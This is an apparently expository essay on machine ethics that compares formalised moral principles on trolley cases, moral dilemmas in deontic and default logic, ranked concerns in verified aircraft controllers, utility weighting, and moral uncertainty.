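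A proof assistant can guarantee that a conclusion follows, but the universal-law test also needs facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) formulates a closely related test for plans of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". In its theft example, ethics supplies a condition that the plan must meet, and evidence about the world shows that the plan fails it. The reasons should be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the act. This causes a difficulty in the trolley cases, because an agent could give the same reason, that killing one person will save five, for throwing the switch and for pushing the man. The verdicts could then differ only because of what would happen if everybody did each of these things.

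### Six principles in three cases

To compare the principles on the trolley cases, let A be 1 if the agent acts, H be 1 if the trolley hits the man, D be 1 if he dies, and F be 1 if the five die.

- Switch: H = A, D = H, F = 1 − A
- Footbridge and Loop: H = A, D = H, F = 1 − H

The agent's only goal is for the five to survive. Being hit and dying are both bad for the man, and the hit counts as a harm in itself, which avoids the closeness problem.

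| Principle | Acting in Switch | Acting in Footbridge | Acting in Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ban on causing death | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Triple effect | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Kant, narrow reading | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant, broad reading | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

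Act utilitarianism permits acting in every case because acting leads to one death instead of five. The ban on causing death, which Berreby and colleagues include as an example of a professional or religious code, forbids acting in every case because D = 1 whenever A = 1.

By the but-for test, the hit is a means in Footbridge and Loop, so double effect forbids acting in both. It permits acting in Switch, where the hit is a side effect that the good outweighs. The narrow Kantian reading uses the same test and also forbids acting in Footbridge and Loop, because the hit affects the man and brings about a goal that does nothing for him. The broad reading forbids acting in all three cases, because it requires only that acting cause the hit.

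Footbridge and Loop have the same equations, so any principle that uses only these equations, the harms and the goal must give the same verdict on both. Triple effect needs an extra fact, and the table follows ACORDA in using whether the act puts the man in the trolley's path. With this fact, triple effect is the only principle in the table whose verdicts match the majority in Hauser and colleagues' survey in all three cases, although the majority for Loop was small.

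The six principles produce only four patterns of verdicts. Double effect matches the narrow Kantian reading in every column, and the ban on causing death matches the broad Kantian reading. A programmer who tested a system only on these cases could implement the wrong principle from either pair without noticing. The trolley cases can't separate the principles in each pair because the man is always both harmed and left out of the agent's goal. The case of Bob's flowers separates both pairs, because giving the flowers harms nobody but still leaves Alice out of the goal. Footbridge on its own distinguishes only utilitarianism from the other five principles.

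### Counting refraining as a cause

The table covers only acting. Lindner and Bentzen's model of Switch doesn't include refraining as an act, so judging refraining requires a second variable, R, which is 1 if the agent refrains. Exactly one of A and R is 1. Replacing the original equation, F = 1 − A, with F = R makes refraining a but-for cause of the five deaths without changing who lives or dies. The new equation changes the verdicts of three principles.

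| Principle | Throwing, F = 1 − A | Refraining, F = 1 − A | Throwing, F = R | Refraining, F = R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Ban on causing death | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Kant, narrow reading | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
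| Kant, broad reading | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad Kantian reading requires the agent to refrain under the original equation. If F = R replaces that equation, refraining causes deaths that affect five people and has no goal that benefits them, so it is forbidden. Throwing the switch is still forbidden because it causes the man's death, so the substitution creates a dilemma that was not in the story.

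Double effect also forbids both options, for a stranger reason. HERA weighs only the consequences that an act causes. With F = R, cancelling the throw does not make the five die, because R is still 0. Throwing the switch therefore no longer causes their survival, so HERA weighs only the harm to the man.

The trouble arises because the but-for test sets R to 0 without setting A to 1 when it checks whether refraining caused the deaths. It therefore examines a situation in which the agent neither throws the switch nor refrains, which the model otherwise rules out. In that situation, the five die under F = 1 − A and survive under F = R, so refraining counts as a cause only under F = R. If the test replaced each act with its alternative, refraining would count as a cause under both equations, and the broad reading would always forbid both acts. HERA's moral distinction between killing and letting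 die therefore depends on what would happen in a situation that can't occur.

The original equation also has a drawback. Lindner and Bentzen model a case in which Alice is drowning and Bob prefers to go about his business. In their equation, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does *not rescue* her, so refraining causes nothing and both readings permit it. To require the rescue, they add a rule that Bob must choose, among the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. If Alice instead drowned when Bob *refrained*, the broad reading would require the rescue without the extra rule. But a programmer who rewrote the equation this way and did the same for Switch would forbid both options there.

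Under the narrow reading, the additional rule requires the agent in Switch to save the five, since refraining has no goals. The choice between the permissible acts then depends on how many people survive, much as in ACORDA.

Rautenbach and Keet acknowledge in a footnote that abstaining might also count as killing, but they consider only direct causes such as pulling the lever. Their divine command verdict on Switch depends on this restriction.

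### From single acts to plans

A robot usually has to choose a sequence of actions. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) adapted the principles to planners, programs that search for a plan, or sequence of actions, leading from a starting state to a goal. A utilitarian who judged each action separately would reject one that temporarily made things worse, even if it were necessary for a much better result. The paper's utilitarian principle therefore compares a plan's final state with every other state the agent could reach.

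In one formalisation of Switch, pulling the lever only changes its position, and the trolley then advances at fixed times. In the matching version of Footbridge, the push immediately kills the man and leaves his body on the track. The formalisation also assigns pushing a utility of −1 and pulling a utility of 0. Its deontological principle forbids any plan that contains an action with negative utility, so it forbids the push only because pushing was labelled as bad. The doctrine of double effect forbids the push both because of this label and because the man's death is used as a means. Only the second reason comes from the causal structure of the scene.

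Plans also complicate the test for means, because two actions can have the same effect. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Cancelling the light from only one of them leaves the object visible, although the light is clearly a means. Lindner and colleagues therefore test cancelling an effect at every combination of the places where it occurs in the plan. But they test only one fact at a time. The deaths of the two men roped together on the footbridge are separate facts, so the definition still fails in that case.

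Checking a plan for actions labelled as bad takes a single pass, but testing combinations of actions takes much more computation. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle forbids a plan if leaving out some of its actions would have avoided a harm that holds at the end, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million subsets to consider. They prove that checking this principle or double effect is co-NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Checking the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe to be harder still.

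Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) describe a system that lets a user choose a principle, suggest a change to a plan and compare the two versions, in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*. In their example, a care robot can lie to a man, Frank, or beg him to exercise. Under the deontological principle, the system explains that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the second is permissible because begging him is not. The programmer had entered both labels, so a user who doubts that lying is wrong here learns nothing from the explanation. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested with users whether such explanations help.

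Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also formalise the first law of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Their version forbids any plan that ends in a harm another plan would have avoided. Pulling the lever in Switch leaves the one man dead, and doing nothing leaves the five dead. Each plan avoids the harm in the other, so the law forbids both. It forbids both options in Footbridge for the same reason. Rewriting the equations so that refraining causes nothing would not change these verdicts, because the principle depends only on whether a harm was avoidable.

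## When every available act is forbidden

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's version of Asimov's law forbids every act available to a robot in Switch. Philosophers disagree about whether a sound morality could ever do this. If it could, a program that forbids every act may be right about the situation. Otherwise, the result always means that somebody made a mistake in the rules or the facts.

### Two candidates for a strict dilemma

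The usual example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to join the Free French forces to avenge him and fight an enemy he considered evil. But the student's mother lived with him, and he was her only consolation. Staying would certainly help her, while joining would serve a much larger cause but might achieve nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* adds to the definition of a strict dilemma the condition that neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of a borrowed weapon doesn't meet this condition. If the owner has gone out of his mind, the borrower should keep the weapon, because preventing harm matters more than returning things on time.

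The student's case may not meet it either. Perhaps he ought to join if he would make a difference to the war, and ought to stay if he wouldn't. He would then be missing a fact, and his duties would not really conflict. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus described a case without this complication, in which identical twins are in mortal danger, a rescuer can save only one, and nothing distinguishes them. Both duties come from a single rule, to save lives, so ranking the rules can't settle which twin to save.

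### Deriving a contradiction

Let A be joining and B be staying. O(A) means that the student ought to do A, C(A) means that he can do A, and the arrow means "if ... then".

1. O(A): he ought to join.
2. O(B): he ought to stay.
3. ¬C(A ∧ B): he can't do both.
4. (O(A) ∧ O(B)) → O(A ∧ B): if he ought to do each, he ought to do both.
5. O(A ∧ B) → C(A ∧ B): if he ought to do both, he can do both.
6. O(A ∧ B), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
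7. C(A ∧ B), from lines 5 and 6, which contradicts line 3.

Lines 1 to 3 describe the dilemma. Line 4 applies the agglomeration principle, under which duties combine, and line 5 applies the principle that ought implies can. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to reject one of these principles or deny that the student is in a strict dilemma.

Lines 1 to 3 don't contradict one another without the two principles. Marcus argued that even the rules behind a dilemma are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them. For example, a defence lawyer has to keep her client's secrets and also tell the court if he commits perjury. These rules are consistent because it is possible that no client ever commits perjury, but they still conflict for a lawyer whose client has. A set of rules can therefore pass a programmer's consistency check and still produce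 a conflict once the program receives the facts of a case.

A shorter proof uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can". Staying rules out joining, so if the student ought to stay, he ought not to join. But he also ought to join, and standard deontic logic doesn't allow an act to be both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the assumptions of this proof harder to reject, although philosophers have mostly argued about the longer one. If a programmer removes only the agglomeration principle from a theorem prover, the prover will therefore still derive a contradiction from a dilemma. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that the agent ought to perform any given act.

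### Denying that strict dilemmas exist

Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not produce dilemmas, probably for the practical reason that a theory that requires two incompatible acts is no guide to what to do. When different rules conflict, someone who takes this view can say that one overrides the other, and which one does can vary from case to case. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but Ross pointed out that the harm may be mild and the promise very important. A defender of the view also doesn't have to say which duty wins in the student's case, since one may override the other even if we can't tell which.

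The twins are harder to explain this way. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some conflicts have no solution but denies that they are dilemmas. On his account, the rescuer's only duty, all things considered, is to save one twin *or* the other. Most people already think about charity this way. Someone who can afford only one useful donation doesn't fail morally by leaving out the other good causes.

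The disjunctive answer is harder to accept when each option is itself a wrong. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will be killed, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. It is strange to say that she simply had a duty to pick one and fulfilled it. Philosophers call this a prohibition dilemma because every option is forbidden, whereas the twins case has two conflicting obligations. Some think the logic of duty may rule out conflicting obligations but still allows prohibition dilemmas. The programs in the trolley literature mostly work by forbidding acts, so the dilemmas they report are usually prohibition dilemmas.

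### Giving up the rule that duties combine

Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen accepted that the dilemma is real and rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. On their view the student has two duties and will fail in one, but he has no duty to fulfil both, which would be impossible. *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* uses an analogy to show why the principle isn't obvious. If Alice can afford a Prius and can afford a Camry, it doesn't follow that she can afford both.

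Dropping agglomeration altogether would block useful reasoning. Suppose a man ought either to drive a patient to hospital or to call an ambulance, and he ought not to drive because he is drunk. He plainly ought to call, but proving this requires first combining the two duties, which can't be done without agglomeration.

Combining duties only when the agent can fulfil them together also fails. If the student ought to join, then by the reasoning in the shorter proof he ought to "join or burn the house down", since joining satisfies that requirement. He also ought not to join, because he ought to stay. He can meet both requirements by staying and burning the house down, so they combine, and he ought to burn the house down. The same steps would make almost any other act obligatory.

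The error is to combine a duty with a consequence of a conflicting duty. Van Fraassen sketched a logic that starts from the original demands and determines which of them the agent can satisfy together. The philosopher John Horty later found that this could be done with default logic, a method from artificial intelligence for reasoning with rules that have exceptions.

### Giving up "ought implies can"

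E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". On their view, the student ought to do something he can't. Opponents can fairly ask for a reason other than dilemmas to doubt the principle, since otherwise each side just rejects the other's premise.

Broken promises may be a counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a borrower gambles away the money he owes, he can't repay it, yet many people would say that he still ought to. A defender of the principle could reply that the borrower did wrong when he gambled, and that his duty now is to do the best he can. Alan Donagan accepted that people can create dilemmas for themselves by wrongdoing, such as making two promises they know to be incompatible, but he didn't think this revealed a flaw in morality. Thomas Hill disagreed and argued that morality should tell people what to do in their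 present situation, however they got into it.

Another option is to restrict the principle. John Holbo proposes that the rules of deontic logic hold only in ideal worlds. In the real world, an agent guided by them should keep looking for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

This question doesn't arise in many programs, because the programmer builds "ought implies can" into the list of acts. A HERA model, for example, allows only one act at a time, so an ethical principle can never require two incompatible acts. The program can still forbid every act on the list.

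### Guilt as evidence

Williams and Marcus also argued from guilt that moral dilemmas exist. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) summarises their argument. Guilt is appropriate only if someone ought to have done otherwise, and in some hard cases it is appropriate whatever the person does. In those cases, therefore, the person ought to have done otherwise whatever they did. The student would feel guilty whether he abandoned his mother or didn't fight, and we would think something was wrong with Sophie if she felt no guilt.

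Opponents reply that the appropriate feeling may be regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong. Guilt, unlike regret, includes the belief that one did wrong. So anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt, and not just terrible regret, is already assuming that he is in a dilemma.

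Guilt may also be understandable without any wrongdoing. The encyclopedia describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. Bill could not have seen the boy coming and is not at fault, but it would be chilling if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology.

These replies seem right to me about the proof, but the feelings do point to something a verdict leaves out. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need acts rightly, but should still make it up to the person he let down. A program that returns only "permissible" doesn't record who was let down.

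### The student's conflict in default logic

A default is a rule that applies unless something blocks it. Horty treats a default's premise as a reason for its conclusion. The student's case has three facts: there is a just war, his mother depends on him, and he can't both join and stay. It has two defaults:

- **W:** if there is a just war, join.
- **M:** if your mother depends on you, stay.

Default logic looks for sets of defaults that the agent could stably act on. A set is stable if it contains exactly those defaults whose premises hold, whose conclusions don't contradict the facts and the conclusions already drawn, and which no stronger default defeats. There are four sets to check:

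| Defaults used | What follows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about what to do | No, because nothing blocks W or M |
| W | Join, don't stay | Yes |
| M | Stay, don't join | Yes |
| W and M | A contradiction with the facts | No, because each blocks the other |

An extension is everything that follows from the facts together with a stable set. There are two here, one in which the student joins and one in which he stays. Horty offers two ways to get from extensions to duties, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Reasons as Defaults*. On the conflict reading, the student ought to do whatever at least one extension supports, while on the disjunctive reading he ought to do only what every extension supports.

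| Is this a duty? | Conflict reading | Disjunctive reading | Either reading, if M outranks W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Yes | No | No |
| Stay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Join and stay | No | No | No |
| Join or stay | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the conflict reading, both duties hold but don't combine, as Williams and van Fraassen wanted. Each act is also forbidden, because one extension contains "don't join" and the other "don't stay". On the disjunctive reading, which matches Brink's view, both acts are permissible. The facts and defaults are the same in both columns, so whether there is a dilemma depends entirely on whether a duty must appear in some extension or in every extension.

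In the last column, M takes priority and defeats W, so the set containing only W is no longer stable. One extension remains, and on both readings the student ought to stay.

Horty's article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) describes how a program can derive such priorities from further defaults. The student might accept that certain help outranks uncertain help, which favours staying with his mother, but also that a wider cause outranks a narrower one, which favours going to war. Without a ranking between these two defaults, there are again two extensions.

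### What a solver returns

The simplest way to write the student's duties in answer set programming is as constraints that discard any set of conclusions in which he does not join or does not stay. If another rule makes him do exactly one of the two, the constraints discard every set, and the solver reports that the program has no answer set. Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program fails in the same way when five people are on the side track and one is on the main track.

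A missing answer set doesn't identify which duties conflict, and a misspelled fact can cause the same result. It also leaves the machine without an action to take while the trolley keeps rolling.

The programmer could instead write the duties as defaults, so that the student joins unless he stays and stays unless he joins. The solver then returns two answer sets, one for each extension. Common solvers have a command-line option to report either what holds in at least one answer set (*brave*) or what holds in all of them (*cautious*). The brave setting matches the conflict reading of moral dilemmas, and the cautious setting matches the disjunctive reading.

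Programs like HERA judge each act separately, so they can return a full list of acts and label them all impermissible. This is more informative, but the labels may still come from the encoding. Changing one equation in Switch was enough to produce a dilemma there. The smart home that refused to evacuate gives a more alarming example. Dennis and Fisher list its options during a night-time fire as turning on the lights, attempting an evacuation, doing both, and doing neither. Their conditions for double effect require the total utility to be positive. If the fire counts as a danger, three of the options fail:

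- Turning on the lights alone costs 1 and saves nobody.
- An evacuation in the dark gets nobody out, for a total of 0.
- Doing neither also gives 0.

Doing both would save everyone, but the program rejects this option because the lights are a harmful means to a good end. The program therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing, in a situation that philosophers would not call a dilemma.

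Vetoing every bad option is safe only if the machine can stop. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a governor that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, and the weapon can then hold its fire. An aircraft running out of fuel has no equivalent option.

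### Choosing the least bad plan

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, presents a control program for an unmanned aircraft that may break its ethical rules if every alternative is worse. Each rule, or "concern", has a numerical rank, which is higher if breaking the rule is more serious. The aircraft normally uses plans that its designers have checked. If none of these is available or working, it requests new ones from a planner, which lists the concerns that each new plan might violate.

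The program compares plans by their most serious violation first. If two plans tie at that rank, the one with fewer violations there is better. If the numbers are also equal, the program moves down to the next rank at which they differ. In one example, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe place to land:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
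| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people has the most serious violation, so the program rejects it. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

In another example, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. Turning left risks the aircraft itself (1) and the runway lights (2), turning right risks the aircraft and a member of staff (3), and going straight on risks a manned aircraft (4). The program turns left, although going straight on would violate only one concern.

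Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, to verify choices like these. They tested an aircraft on a collision course with an erratic intruder aircraft. They proved that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a similar property for a robot's ethical governor.

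The proof shows that the program obeys the ranking, but not that the ranking is right. The printed code for the brake failure has the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. Under the published definition, an aircraft with those ranks would go straight on into the manned aircraft. The reported choice was to turn left, so the reversal is probably a mistake in the article. A model checker would not catch it, though, because the aircraft would still be following its policy.

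The result also depends on how finely the programmer divides the concerns. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), by the same four researchers, returns to emergency landings with only four concerns, which, as Dennis and Fisher restate them, cover people, animals, the aircraft and property. The researchers checked that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available. But the road and the field with power lines each violate only the property concern, so they tie. The road was better in the earlier article because that article used a finer list of concerns.

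### Does the ranking resolve the dilemma?

If the ranks are morally correct, the duty to protect people overrides the duty to protect the road, so the aircraft never faced a strict dilemma, only a conflict with an unpleasant solution. Dennis and colleagues, however, describe a program in which all the concerns remain in force at once and the aircraft acts unethically when every other option would be worse. On their description, landing on the road is still wrong, and the ranking only determines which wrong the aircraft commits.

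The aircraft lands in the same place under either description. Behaviour afterwards can also be the same, since Ross's point about promises implies that an overridden duty can still leave something to repair. A program could therefore keep a list of the concerns it violated and pass it to someone who can apologise or pay for the damage. Dennis and colleagues' program already stores the violated concerns, although they added this only for verification.

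The case of the twins shows the limits of ranking more clearly. Saving either one leaves the other to die, so the two plans violate the same concern and the program classes them as equally ethical and can pick one at random. On Brink's view, this fulfils the only duty the rescuer had, but on Marcus's, the rescuer has still failed the other twin. The random choice ends the deliberation but doesn't settle which view is right.

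Switch also produces a tie, which is harder to accept. The program records whether a plan violates a concern, but not how badly. One death and five deaths both violate the concern about people, so they count the same unless the planner lists each death separately.

Some concerns may be impossible to rank against each other. As *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* explains, Thomas Nagel argued that values come from different sources, which we can't always compare, so some conflicts between values may have no resolution. Dennis and colleagues exclude this possibility by requiring a complete ranking within each phase of flight. They concede that the method would need changing if phases overlapped. One phase might rank concern X above Y and another rank Z above Y, leaving X and Z unranked against each other. The aircraft could not then determine whether it was worse to violate X or Z.

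*Formal Raising* (2026) builds on this research and proposes keeping the ranking of priorities but making it configurable. It also proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development and explanations of how the system resolved each conflict. These explanations can identify which concern the system overrode, but whoever set the priorities still has to justify them.

Marcus concluded instead that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. For the aircraft low on fuel, this would mean carrying more fuel or turning back sooner, and no ranking of landing sites includes either option.

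## Weighing harms with numbers

Dennis and colleagues' aircraft program can rank a plan that kills one person equal to a plan that kills five, because it records only whether a plan violates a concern. Scoring outcomes with numbers separates the two plans, but the programmer then has to decide how much worse one harm is than another, for any two harms the machine might have to compare.

### From counting deaths to thresholds

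The simplest utility function counts deaths. If d(a) is the number of people who die when the agent does a, then:

U(a) = −d(a)

An act is permissible if no alternative has a higher score, so this rule requires both pushing the man in Footbridge and throwing the switch in Switch.

If the outcomes are uncertain, the program can weight each possible outcome s by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(s if a) × U(s)

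Suppose the driver might brake in time, so that the five die with probability p if nobody throws the switch. Refraining scores −5p and throwing the switch scores −1, so throwing it is permissible only if p is at least 0.2. If the man on the side track has a 30% chance of surviving by clinging to the tunnel wall, throwing the switch scores −0.7 and the cut-off falls to 0.14.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait two hours for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. Each death has a utility of −10. If Hal takes the insulin, there is a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die, giving an expected utility of −5. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying each hour and so a 16% chance of surviving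 both. Waiting scores −8.4, so taking the insulin has the higher expected utility.

Harms also differ in kind. With a weight w for each kind of harm h, and n(a) for the number of people who suffer it, the rule becomes:

U(a) = −Σ w(h) × n(a, h)

Kolker and colleagues object to this with an example in which an injury scores −10 and a death −100, so ten injuries are as bad as a death. With those weights, a program would divert a trolley about to injure eleven people onto a track where it would kill one. If a death scored −1,000 instead, the program would do the same to prevent 101 injuries. Surveys can supply weights that people accept on average, but any finite weights allow enough small harms to outweigh a death.

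An absolute constraint rules out such trades for the acts it covers. Let V(a) be the number of times an act violates the constraint. Then a is permissible if:

V(a) = 0, and U(a) ≥ U(b) for every b with V(b) = 0

If the constraint prohibits pushing people in front of trolleys, the program must refrain in Footbridge, even with a million people on the track. In Switch, neither act violates the constraint, so the program counts deaths and throws the switch. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) applies a rule of this form to agents that learn by trial and error. The utility represents the agent's mission, such as getting quickly from one place to another, and a formula in deontic logic prohibits certain ways of carrying it out.

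Other programs imitate an absolute constraint with a very large weight. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style environments for testing learning agents. In one, doing nothing kills five people, pulling a lever kills three, and pushing a bystander kills only the bystander. One norm prohibits personally harming someone, and a lower-ranked norm requires the agent to minimise harm. The program scores the agent's behaviour from 0 to 1 on each norm, then combines the scores with a weight of 200 for the first norm and 1 for the second.

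| Act | Avoiding personal harm | Minimising harm | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Pull the lever | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Push the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |

Pushing comes last because the second score can never exceed 1, so it can't make up for losing the first. This imitation of an absolute constraint breaks down when the risk of a violation is small. A plan with a 0.4% chance of personally harming someone loses 0.8 of the 200 points, and saving all five can make up for this. Rosen and colleagues set the weights so that a difference of at least 0.01 on the higher norm always outweighs the lower one, but a 0.4% risk makes a difference of only 0.004. A truly absolute constraint against any chance of harming someone would instead forbid almost everything a robot can do.

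Many people who wouldn't push a man to save five would push him to save a million. The simplest way to encode such a threshold is a fixed penalty K for each violation:

U(a) = −d(a) − K × V(a)

With K = 50, pushing the man scores −51, so the program does not push him to save five people but does push him to save 52. Another encoding switches the constraint off when more than 51 people would otherwise die, and then counts only deaths. When there is one man to push, the two encodings give the same answer except at exactly 51 people, where the first produces a tie.

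They can differ when there are two men who could be pushed. Suppose 102 people are in danger, and pushing one man would save 100 of them while pushing the other would save the remaining two.

| Act | Deaths | Score with the penalty | Score with the constraint off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push nobody | 102 | −102 | −102 |
| Push the first man | 3 | −53 | −3 |
| Push both men | 2 | −102 | −2 |

The penalty permits only the first push, because each push must save enough people to outweigh its own penalty. With the constraint off, the program also kills the second man to save two people, which it would never do if only those two were in danger. A programmer therefore has to choose a type of threshold as well as a number, because a rule that the constraint gives way in an emergency specifies neither.

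### Can every theory be written as a ranking?

The penalty K makes a prohibition look like a fact about outcomes, because a world in which somebody pushed a man counts as worse than one with the same deaths and no push. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's general recipe for doing this. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the rewritten theory counts a broken promise as a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, that consequence takes priority over all others. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Martin Peterson and Douglas Portmore among the philosophers who think the recipe works for any plausible moral theory. If they are right, a programmer can use utility functions without excluding any such theory.

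Brown argues that some theories can't be rewritten. He requires only that the new theory give the same verdicts, not that it explain them in the same way. He counts a theory as consequentialist if it fits exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, so that an act is right whenever its outcome ranks at least as high as every alternative. Let R(i, A) be the set of right options for agent i when the available options are A. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

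- **Agent neutrality:** R(i, A) = R(j, A) for any two agents i and j.
- **No moral dilemmas:** R(i, A) is never empty.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

The familiar view that you may not kill one person even to stop somebody else from killing two fails the first condition. A program that subtracts K for every killing, whoever does it, would score your killing at −K and the other person's two at −2K, so it would rank killing the one as better. The programmer can fix this by subtracting K only for the agent's own killings, but then each agent has a different ranking. A defender could say that everyone is still maximising the same thing, much as two runners both aim to win. Brown replies that many different rankings would fit the same verdicts, so no single one is *the* good. This objection matters less to someone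 programming a single robot, which needs only its own ranking.

Theories that allow strict dilemmas fail the second condition. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's version of Asimov's law forbids both acts in Switch. A program that permits whatever scores highest will always permit at least one act, so no utility function can reproduce the law's verdict.

One way around this is to let some outcomes be incomparable. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, neither act meets the definition of right, and the dilemma survives. Brown rejects this because an option is surely one of the best if no other option is better. He imagines promising to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taking them to Salisbury Cathedral. If no sight is more impressive, the friend can't complain just because the cathedral and Stonehenge are incomparable. If "best" is understood this way,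 both acts are permissible and the dilemma disappears. *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* (2020) describes five other ways to reproduce theories that allow dilemmas, but concludes that each either creates dilemmas where there intuitively are none or needs an unsupported assumption.

HERA's Pareto principle fails the third condition. Suppose a trolley is about to crush both of Ann's legs and both of Bob's, and the agent can save both of Ann's legs, one of Ann's, or one of Bob's. The principle forbids saving only one of Ann's, since saving both is better for her and no worse for Bob. It permits saving one of Bob's, because every other option is worse for him. But if the agent can't save both of Ann's legs, the principle permits saving one of hers or one of his. No fixed ranking fits both choices, because saving one of Ann's legs would have to rank below saving one of Bob's in the first and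 equal to it in the second. Brown finds the same pattern in theories that accept any result at least 80% as good as the best. Such a theory permits saving 80 people instead of 100, but not when saving 120 is also an option.

Brown thinks his result helps consequentialism, because it shows that the theory has substantive content, such as the claim that dilemmas don't exist. But the rewriting is of little use to a programmer, because his proof ranks y at least as high as x whenever y would be right in a choice between the two. Anyone who builds a utility function this way must already know whether pushing is wrong, so they can't use the function to find out.

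### Uncertainty between theories

A programmer may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and to choose the act with the highest expected score across theories:

EC(a) = Σ C(i) × W(i, a)

C(i) is the credence in theory i, and W(i, a) is how choiceworthy a is according to that theory. Suppose the programmer has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which pushing the man gains 4 units, for five lives saved and one lost. The remaining 0.2 is in a theory on which pushing costs k units. Refraining scores 0 on both. Pushing then scores:

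0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × k = 3.2 − 0.2k

This is positive only if k is below 16, so the program pushes the man if k is 10 but not if k is 20.

The two theories don't fix k, which the programmer needs in order to know how many lives a violation is worth. The second theory implies that pushing is worse than refraining, and multiplying all its scores by ten would leave its verdicts unchanged. It might also imply that pushing is four times as bad as lying, but that ratio only compares two of its own scores and doesn't convert either into lives.

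A large enough k also lets an unlikely theory determine the decision. With a credence of only 0.01 in the second theory and k = 1,000, pushing scores 3.96 − 10 = −6.04, and the program refrains. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define this problem mathematically and propose using a median, or an average that leaves out extreme scores. In the original example, the median score for pushing, weighted by credence, would be 4 whatever the value of k, so the program would push the man even if pushing were the worst act imaginable under the second theory.

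### Trolley problems in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested several ways of combining moral theories on simulated agents. The agents learned by trial and error in a gridworld, a small world of squares. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people, and the agent can divert it by standing on a switch. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while the paper's simplified version of deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

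| Environment | Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley onto one person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Divert the trolley onto two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
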